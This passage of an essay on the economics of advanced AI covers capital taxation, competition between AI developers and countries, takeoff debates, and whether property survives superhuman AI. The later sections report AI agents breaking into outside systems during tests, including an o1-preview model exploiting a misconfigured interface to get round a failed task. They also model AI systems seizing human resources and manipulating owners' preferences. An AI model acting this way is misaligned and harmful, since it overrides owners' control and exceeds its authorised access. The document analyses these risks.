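Imas is somewhat more hopeful. If freely available AI models stay only a few months behind the best ones, he told Patel, AI may be like electricity, where most of the gains went to users, rather than social media, where they went to the platforms. A country such as Nigeria could then share in the gains by buying a broad index of shares. Trammell would put this ahead of retraining workers, though he would do both. At an annual return of 30%, $100 invested today would be worth about $19,000 in twenty years. That could prevent much poverty, but an index only preserves a country's share of the world's capital, so it would not close the gap with rich countries.

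### A larger capital share, or all of it

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objects that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to a share of 100%. He describes a middle case in which machines replace workers easily but not completely, and capital's share settles at perhaps 60% or 70%. For the share to approach 100%, he argues, the return on one more machine would have to exceed depreciation plus the return savers require, however many machines there already were. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. If savers want another 3%, the return on new machines could never fall below 33% a year.

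Today's capital would fail that test, since a dollar of it produces only about 30 cents of output a year. A machine that produced twice its value in a year, as in the earlier example of 90% growth, would pass easily. Albrecht also seems to overstate the effect of obsolescence. A chip loses value when a newer one does more for the same money, which is bad for its owner but lets next year's savings buy more computing power. He is right that a shortage of land or energy could stop accumulation, but the gains would then go to landowners, not workers.

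Even when capital is a perfect substitute for labour, labour's share of income falls to zero only if capital keeps growing. In the earlier table, workers still earned 17% of income when capital was a perfect substitute and had grown tenfold. Albrecht treats perfect substitution as a separate route to a labour share of zero that works regardless of how much capital there is, but both routes depend on accumulation.

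The middle case still matters because an economy could spend decades in it, and some of the conclusions above already apply there. Income inequality tends to rise with capital's share of income, because capital is more concentrated than earning ability. Governments that rely on taxing wages also lose revenue as that share rises. Catch-up growth would weaken as labour mattered less, but might not end.

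The stronger claims, that capital's share approaches 100% and that countries and families without capital can't work their way up, require full automation. For inequality to grow without limit, some people must also keep saving more or earning more than others, their heirs must not squander the money, and the law must keep protecting human owners. Many of the essay's critics doubt that the law will do so.

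### Who would pay a capital tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that in the middle case such a tax would hurt workers.

Suppose capital earns a third of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy, savers insist on 4% after tax, and the government introduces a 20% tax on capital income. Machines must now earn 5% before tax, so people invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that. Ignoring depreciation, wages eventually fall by about 11%. Workers lose 7% of the original output in wages, while the tax raises only 6%, so they end up slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

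This calculation applies to the long run. For the first few years, owners would pay most of the tax because their machines are already built. Workers would also lose less if the rich kept saving when returns fell. Albrecht notes that a worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving abroad but wouldn't keep owners from consuming it instead of investing.

With full automation and machines that are perfect substitutes for workers, wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, so a capital tax slows growth but doesn't lower wages. If owners reinvest half of a 40% return, capital grows by 20% a year. A 20% tax on the return, with the revenue spent on consumption, cuts that growth to 16%, which after 25 years leaves the economy 57% smaller than it would be without the tax. But the economy is still 41 times its original size, and the tax raises about eight times the economy's original annual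 output each year. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally that a very small tax could support everyone in such a world, provided people still controlled a government able to collect it.

### Whether unequal ownership would matter

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. Like Smith, he expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later.

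But former farmers found work that machines could not do, and even if robots could make plenty for everyone, people who owned no robots would still need someone to give them a share of the output. Thompson's better argument is that inequality amid abundance is a problem mainly if people still compare themselves with others. If they do, he argues, they will presumably also still want things from other people, such as art, company and status, and will pay for them. As with Imas's relational sector, this demand could keep many people in work while most income still went to the owners of machines.

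Zvi summarises a narrower objection from the economist Tom Holden, who thinks the inequality that matters is in consumption, not wealth. Someone who owns a thousand factories but lives modestly takes little away from anyone else. If capital is the only input, taxing it slows growth, so the government should tax consumption instead.

Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay agreeing that a flat consumption tax, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving. But they say it would not stop ownership from concentrating, which concerns them partly because ownership brings political power. Zvi shares the worry about political power, although he sees nothing wrong with someone else owning a galaxy if he has plenty himself and the political system is stable.

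### Taxing consumption, capital and inheritance

A person with $1,000 and a return of 10% can spend $1,000 now or $1,100 next year. If a consumption tax doubles all prices in both years, the money buys $500 worth of goods now or $550 worth next year, so waiting still earns 10%. With a 50% tax on capital income instead, the person can spend $1,000 now or $1,050 next year, which halves the reward for saving. The consumption tax works like a one-off levy on existing wealth, which people can't avoid by investing less. But if the rich expect a lower rate later, they can postpone their spending.

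*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying mainly on consumption taxes once labour income shrinks. In its model, the most a labour tax can raise as a share of output is x/(1 + εx), where x is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output today but would be 9.5% if labour's share fell to 10%. A labour tax could no longer raise 25% of GDP, about what all US taxes raise together, once labour's share fell below about 29%, well before full automation. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise the same amount.

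With no labour income, a high enough consumption tax could in theory make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade a very high rate or make more things at home to avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see a supporting role for capital taxes. These would become the main source of revenue only if autonomous AI systems started using most resources for their own purposes, because a tax on human consumption would miss those resources. Their proposal assumes that such systems would pay the tax, and in their simplest model of this case, the best annual rate on AI-held capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

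Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than taxes on the living, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every child. Zvi objects that the very rich might no longer die. Even if they did, trusts and foundations would be a problem because they can last indefinitely.

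If only one country taxes capital heavily, it risks losing that capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If capital doesn't wear out, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the other after about eight years at a return of 5%, and in less than a year at a return of 100%. Other countries can now put pressure on tax havens because havens have small economies, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow those countries. Trammell and Patel consider taxes on land and minerals useful because owners can't move these resources abroad, but the taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of income.

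### Public ownership

Governments could instead give people shares in companies, a policy called universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues compare it with a tax-funded universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. They find that either policy could reduce income inequality under both partial and full automation, but only universal basic capital changes who owns the machines. Payments from the shares would also rise automatically with capital income, whereas owners could lobby to keep a basic income growing more slowly. Governments would have to prevent people from selling their shares, or ownership would concentrate again.

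This comparison leaves out some of the main issues in the dispute. Growiec and colleagues assume that the distribution of each kind of wealth stays as unequal as it is now unless policy changes it, so their framework contains no Piketty-style spiral of rising wealth concentration. They also don't model how much people save, so they can't estimate how much each policy would reduce growth.

They are also more pessimistic than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use. In their framework, AI software becomes so plentiful after full automation that its share of income vanishes, and nearly all income comes from chips and robots. A tax on software alone would then raise almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the full price that consumers pay for AI services, which includes the cost of the chips, so that tax could still raise money.

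Imas prefers shares to a basic income because, he told Patel, people who rely on a government cheque depend on whoever is in power, while shareholders have property rights. However, a share programme would do little for someone who lost a job within the next six months, and its managers might choose the wrong companies. Trammell suggested using a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everyone, which would avoid seizing a company simply because it was famous.

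At the extreme, the state could own everything and pay each citizen an equal income. Trammell and Patel note that this would not require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could still compete and respond to prices. But it would give all economic power to whoever controlled the state, so they prefer spreading ownership widely.

A public fund could start buying shares now, while no one knows how far automation will go. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because the shares would gain most if AI greatly raised income from capital, which is also when people without capital would need the money most. A government that waited until full automation was obviously coming would probably pay much more for the same shares.

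## Competition between developers and between countries

Innovators have usually kept very little of the benefit from their inventions. Rivals copied new products, prices fell, and most of the benefit went to customers. AI might repeat this pattern, unless one developer or country gets so far ahead that nobody can copy it in time. If the pattern does repeat, a public fund that bought shares in AI developers would collect little, because it could collect only from what those companies kept.

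### Who gained from earlier innovations

William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains they created between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarises his paper. An innovator collects about 7% of the gain to society in the first year. That extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals imitate or improve on the product, while customers go on benefiting. After ten years, the innovator collects less than 1% of each year's gain.

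The share of gains that innovators keep varies by industry. Nobody owns the science of weather forecasting, so advances in it lead to lower prices, while patents let drug companies keep much more. Nordhaus thought that computing and internet firms kept even less than average, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. In the late 1990s, investors valued these firms roughly as if they would keep 90% of the gains. Their market value rose by about $6 trillion, of which at most $400 billion was justified by Nordhaus's estimates.

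AI models are also expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so their developers may keep little of the value they add to the economy. That wouldn't protect wages, though, because the owners of chips, robots and land could still earn most of the income.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the two argued about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all others. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many firms that trade with and learn from each other. Yudkowsky thought a single AI that could redesign itself might improve too fast for others to keep up.

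Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make a team better at improving its own computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s, he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

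Engelbart understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else, but Hanson argues that useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A closed project gives up that help. Hanson doubts that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if it had seen a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved people's tools but left their brains unchanged. In his account, natural selection produced cats and people while itself hardly changing, and people with much the same brains as the first farmers then produced science and machines. An AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the thing that does the inventing. He compares this to a wheelbarrow that moves faster the further you push it. If the AI is too weak to improve itself much, nothing happens, but above some threshold its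 abilities rise sharply.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, while his own forecast used ideas about innovation that social scientists had tested for decades. He also pointed out that growth economists already distinguish changes that raise output once from changes that raise the growth rate, and asked whether Yudkowsky's distinction was any different. Yudkowsky conceded that his analogies supported qualitative predictions at best. They support the possibility of a threshold, but don't show where it is or how quickly an AI above it would improve.

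The two men largely agreed about what makes a leader's advantage larger or smaller. Hanson listed factors such as these:

| Makes the lead larger | Makes the lead smaller |
|---|---|
| Past wins make further wins easier | Firms need inputs from each other |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Information leaks to rivals |
| The first to claim a resource can cheaply defend it | Rivals share standards and designs |

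Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left far more room for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's whole list of causes but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason for AIs to build up a larger advantage than human teams with good tools.

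The disagreement is largely about whether a project gains more from its own improvements or from everyone else's. Since 2008, developers have built leading AI systems with purchased chips and widely published methods, which seems to fit Hanson's view better. But people still direct the research, so this is only weak evidence about an AI that could do the research alone.

Hanson still held his view fifteen years later. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects that some time in the next few centuries the whole world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, and then double every few months or faster. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he adds that a takeover by one project would require an advance that was very sudden, improved abilities broadly, and was kept secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. A reader replied that the first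 two would probably occur together, since an AI that can improve itself might make fast progress at many things. If each of the three has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%, but it rises to 1% if the first two always occur together.

### Christiano's argument for continuous progress

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that competition makes a sudden jump unlikely. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the economy would still be extremely valuable, so many firms would already be investing heavily. Whoever built the better system would then be selling into an economy that earlier systems had changed.

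Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, so growth would reach roughly 19% a year for several years before it reached 100%. People call this a "slow takeoff", but it implies that AI changes the economy sooner than a fast takeoff would. When Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the essay, both started from the premise that they disagree mainly about the period before superintelligence.

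The history of technology mostly supports Christiano, since most inventions had useful but inferior predecessors. The main counterexample, which Yudkowsky uses, is the human brain. Chimpanzees have similar brains but no slightly worse version of science. However, evolution did not select for scientific ability, whereas AI developers have investors looking for the next profitable step. Developers are therefore less likely to overlook a valuable intermediate system, though they could still miss one if a small change in design produced a large change in ability.

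Even if progress is continuous, the leader may not have close rivals. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, even though neither developer has made a jump.

### How accelerating growth widens a lead

When two countries' economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. If they start at 1 and 0.9 and grow by 3% a year, they reach about 2.7 and 2.4 after 33 years, and the second is still 90% as large as the first.

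Now suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that dY/dt = 0.03Y². The larger economy initially grows 3% a year and the smaller 2.7%. If they neither trade with nor copy each other, each follows the path Y = Y₀/(1 − 0.03Y₀t), where Y₀ is its starting size and t is time in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
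| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 56% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.7 | 68% |
| 33 | 100 | 8.3 | 92% |

For the first twenty years, hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two economies. The smaller economy always reaches a given size 3.7 years after the larger one. At the start, the larger economy grows by about 11% in 3.7 years, but by the end it grows twelvefold in that time.

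Copying narrows the gap but may not close it. If the smaller economy always matched the larger one's size a year earlier, it would stand at 25 in year 33 instead of 8.3, a quarter of the larger economy's size. To keep their relative sizes stable, the smaller economy would have to copy faster as growth sped up.

The result also depends on how strongly growth accelerates. The example assumes that doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, but Roodman estimated that it raises the rate by about 46%. With that weaker effect, the leader would still pull away, but more slowly, and the smaller economy would be at about 36 when the larger one reached 100.

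The isolated regions Kremer studied, such as Tasmania, are the nearest historical parallel to economies that can't copy each other. Industrial latecomers such as Japan could import machines and ideas, and for a time they grew faster than the countries they learned from. Whether AI would widen or narrow the economic gaps between countries depends heavily on how much technology still crosses borders.

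### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economically without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. He starts from the equation above and raises several objections to it.

Trade changes which economies one should compare. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three quarters traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger economy in the equation and would outgrow a United States that did not trade with them. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, and he considers it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial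 Revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world's output would go from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, which would give the United States more than 70% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Producing advanced chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and a United States cut off from the Dutch company ASML would have to work out how to build the machines that print them. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share, though, and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms. Dependence on foreign suppliers therefore means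 that a country trying to outgrow the world could lose output, but a government that cared mainly about its relative position might accept that loss.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader's discoveries by learning from its products, publications and former employees. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any model they can access over the internet, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

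Davidson describes American AI systems instructing workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States, so much of the new machinery would be too. If those robots then built more robots, production would continue to spread from there. Competing AI companies would drive down the price of their advice, and the German factory might keep most of the gain. A government that wanted to prevent this spread would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

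A commenter on the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to become much harder once AI systems did the research. No person would know the important secrets, so foreign governments would have nobody to bribe or recruit, and it might be easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. The commenter thought that even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of months or years and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good argument about spying and staff who change jobs, but it doesn't apply to products that customers can study. A country that sold nothing abroad would also give up the gains from trade that made its lead valuable.

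Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks a US-led bloc might do this to authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips, or a small group might do it after seizing power. He expects much copying by default, and considers this the most uncertain part of his argument.

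Members of such a bloc might also worry about being left behind by each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who expected this might prefer a rule against breaking away. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

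A lead might also be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks the leader could keep its lead by claiming new resources first, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system would keep its position even after everyone had the same technology.

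### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by automating research before its rivals and then buying most of the available chips. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion.

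Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of machines and has nine months. It ends with $512 trillion if the machines double every month, but $1.7 trillion if they double once a year, about the rate Davidson expected soon after AGI. He later raised his estimate of the plan's chances, because a company that had just been through a software explosion might have AI well beyond AGI. The plan still requires the government to let one company build an industrial base larger than the country's own, which any government would have strong security reasons to prevent.

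### The AI market in 2026

The present market looks more like Hanson's picture, at least for AI models. OpenAI's models had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023, December 2024, August 2025 and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. But a lead can be brief. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, announced version 4.3 of its index on 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

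Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In September, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best one (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*), about 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months, but copying has sometimes been quick. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Davidson describes R1 as copying and improving on American training techniques.

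The chip market is much more concentrated. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled to $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Developers can copy each other's methods much faster than anyone can build a competing chip industry, so for now much of what customers and investors spend on AI goes to the suppliers of scarce hardware. Nordhaus's 2% may prove about right for developers but far too low for chip makers.

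These shared suppliers also affect how far one developer can pull ahead. A leader that buys more chips gives its suppliers a reason to expand, and its rivals can buy some of the extra output. This is the interdependence in Hanson's list, and it fails if the leader buys up most of the supply for years ahead or if a government decides who may buy. A concentrated chip industry makes it harder for a leader to be self-sufficient, but it also helps a bloc exclude everyone else.

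### Competitors that can be copied

Models of competition assume that one can count the competitors. Kulveit points out that this may be impossible with AI systems, because people can copy them, split them into different versions, merge them or run any number of instances at once. He considers it an open problem where one AI agent ends and another begins.

Market shares may be a poor measure of competition when AI systems make business decisions. Antitrust authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share in percent and adding up the results. Ten firms with 10% each score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose all ten firms let copies of the same AI model set their prices. The score is still 1,000, but the copies might respond to each other so predictably that prices settle near the monopoly level without any agreement between the firms. A highly concentrated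 market could also behave more competitively than its score suggests if one company ran thousands of agents with different instructions and let them bid against each other.

Kulveit makes a related point about the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because giving instructions to employees is sometimes cheaper than buying each service on a market. AI could make both much cheaper. Large firms might break up into networks of contractors, or one firm might absorb whole industries because its AI managers could coordinate them. The number of companies, or even countries, may therefore become a poor measure of competition.

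### Pressure to remove people from decisions

Competition also affects how much control people keep inside each firm. Suppose human approval of an AI's decisions adds 5% to a company's costs, and its profit margin is 4%. If rivals drop the approval and cut their prices to match, the company has to do the same or lose money, even though every manager involved might prefer that people still checked. When this happens across an economy and its government, it is one route to gradual disempowerment.

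*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the same pressure on whole countries. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can fully replace workers and researchers. Sytsma runs a growth model from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

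A few extreme runs make these averages much higher. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points, and if that gap stayed constant, Agent World would be only about two thirds larger than Tool World after twenty years. In some runs, Agent World ends up thousands of times larger or more. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the AI agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Agent World's faster growth also follows partly from Sytsma's assumption that population growth limits research only in Tool World.

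The gains also come late in the replacement of human researchers. In runs where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045, while partial replacement brings much smaller gains. One would expect this if people are the weak links in research. So the incentive to remove people might be strongest when few are left and their judgement would be the last check on what the AI was doing.

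Sytsma assumes that developers have made the agents safe, so his figures are the most a country could gain. He calculates that Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth. That is a large sum, but Charles Jones's baseline figure for spending on AI risk, 16% of GDP a year, would total 1.6 times a year's GDP over a decade. A world government might therefore reasonably choose Tool World. A single country that chose it would lose all of the growth but get only part of the safety, because others could still build the agents.

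Firms have their own reasons to keep people in charge. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its owner to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. Some customers will pay for human oversight, and a law that requires every firm to get human approval removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so. These reasons are weaker when the harm is less visible or is spread over everyone rather than falling on the firm that caused it.

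### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company then dropped this promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals can defend this change, since pausing would let them take the lead. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the condition for pausing would rarely be met when the pressure to compromise on safety was greatest.

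Developers did pause later in the year, after their own systems caused trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

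These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about racing, because the companies gave up time while their rivals continued. But the pauses were short or limited to particular work, and they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or alarmed governments. Rivals also gain more from a pause as progress speeds up. During a two-week pause, a rival whose abilities double every four months gains about 8%, while one whose abilities double every month gains nearly 40%.

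On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

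A company can take the first step without falling far behind. The other two require rivals to slow down together, and not all of them agree that they should. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had itself chosen to delay a model over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5, which took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index.

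## Whether property and trade survive superhuman AI

The growth models described so far assume that a robot's owner receives what it earns. They leave out the possibility that the robot keeps the money, that courts ignore the owner's claim, or that someone takes the robot by force. Economists can usually ignore these possibilities because, in a country with working courts, people do better by buying a neighbour's goods than by fighting for them. Whether buying is better depends on who would win a fight and how much each side needs the other, and superhuman AI could change both.

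### The premises behind human-owned wealth

Zvi lists what has to be true for Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality to hold. They state the economic premises, such as full automation and little redistribution, but he considers others implicit. People have to survive and remain the main owners of capital. They have to make sensible investment decisions even though AI can outthink them, and the law has to protect property claims of any size indefinitely. A human government also has to be able to collect the proposed taxes. Zvi agrees that the conclusion follows from these premises but finds several of them absurd.

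He especially doubts that people would remain the main owners. AI systems instructed to seek the highest returns would earn them, so if the law let AI systems own capital, they would end up with nearly all of it. If the law forbade this, he expects that AI systems would find it very hard to trade. An informal post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a reason to doubt the second prediction. A person can let an AI system invest for them without checking any of its decisions, so competition doesn't obviously favour AI systems that own the money themselves. The person would still be the legal owner but would depend entirely on the system's loyalty.

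Kulveit warns that forecasts of this kind often rest on many unexamined premises. If a forecast needs ten independent premises and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. But the premises on Zvi's list are closely related. If people keep control of AI, they will probably also keep their governments and their property, so the whole list could be almost as likely as its least likely item.

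### When taking pays better than trading

Economics courses teach that trade makes both sides better off than isolation. Byrnes points out that this ignores a third option, killing people and taking their belongings, which is sometimes the most profitable. He regards AGI as a new intelligent species that will eventually be faster, smarter and more numerous than people. Anyone who knows the history of colonialism would ask what such a species wants and which side would have the weapons.

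A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Suppose trade with people is worth G a year to a group of AI systems that discount the future at a rate r, so that trading forever is worth G/r. If people's land, energy and machines are worth H to the AI systems, and taking them would cost C, trade is the better choice as long as

G/r > H − C.

With G at 5, r at 5%, H at 150 and C at 80, trade is worth 100 and seizure is worth 70. If AI improves until people have little to offer (G = 1) and can hardly resist (C = 10), trade is worth 20 and seizure is worth 140. Faster growth could have a similar effect. If r rose to 30% and the other numbers kept their original values, trade would be worth only about 17, while seizure would still be worth 70. The comparison leaves out any concern the AI systems might have for people, and giving them that concern is a large part of the alignment problem.

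In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the Solar System's plentiful resources would not lead a superintelligence to leave people alone. Suppose it built a shell around the Sun to collect all the energy. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He also wouldn't pay someone $77 for a biscuit if he could buy it for less elsewhere.

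Comparative advantage doesn't protect the weaker side, because the theory assumes that both sides survive and keep their land. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25. That country would gain more from conquest than from trade if seizing the other's land saved it more than one hour, after accounting for the effort of war. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers in America could often profit more from Native Americans' land than from their labour.

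Yudkowsky's argument works well against the claim that abundance alone would protect people. It is much weaker if a superintelligence cares about people even slightly, since sparing them would use so little of its resources. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that the size of the Solar System would then hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that already reaches Earth. The outcome depends on whether developers can give an AI any lasting concern for people, and he thinks they can't.

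Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might want so much energy because companies are training AIs to solve very hard problems, which rewards persistence. OpenAI tested its o1-preview model by asking it to break into a computer program, but the program failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. If a company built an AI that was content with very little, Yudkowsky expects that it or a rival would soon build a more ambitious and more profitable one.

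The o1 episode is evidence of persistence at a task, which is different from wanting the Sun's entire output. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer also got into outside computer systems without authorisation. Earlier machines such as looms never did this, so some AI systems are already more than passive capital. But these agents were mostly working on tests that people had set them, and their developers could still stop them, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI would try to acquire property or defeat its owners.

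### What enforces a property title

Kulveit writes that owning something often means having your name in a database kept by a state or a company. That record has value because the state can identify people who break the rules, can use force against them, and is willing to do so. Communist and colonial governments have shown how quickly property can disappear when the state is unwilling to protect it. Economic models usually take enforcement as given, so assuming that property will be secure after AGI also means assuming something about who governs. Kulveit expects people's share of capital and military power to shrink towards zero, and expects them to lose control of the state as well.

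The threat could also come from other people. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people control all the AI systems and robots. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. Employers have shared their gains with workers partly because they needed them, and workers could strike. Striking gives workers no leverage if their labor isn't needed, and a robot army would readily fire on a crowd. The 10,000 could therefore trade among themselves and leave everyone else to cope alone.

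If this is right, universal basic capital would give people less security than it seems to. The essay calls shares "just pieces of paper" if a few people control the machines that hold all the power. It suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key that the AI needs before it will act on an order, so that large groups could block its use. The essay leaves open how to design this so that no single person could paralyse a country but a million people acting together would have real power.

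### Owners whose preferences can be changed

People could also keep legal title to their property but lose control of it if AI systems influence what they want. Economists usually treat people's preferences as given and fairly stable. Kulveit compares a person among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with parents. The parents can change what the child wants by manipulation or pressure, but often they only need to explain the consequences or offer something new. The law allows much of this influence but forbids some of it because adults could easily exploit children.

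An AI adviser might similarly persuade an heir to put a fortune into projects that serve the adviser's aims. Every transfer would be voluntary and legal. Kulveit thinks people may need some of the legal protection children now have, which would be hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests. Ruan (2026) concludes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if an AI system helps create the wants it satisfies, what people choose to buy is weaker evidence of what is good for them.

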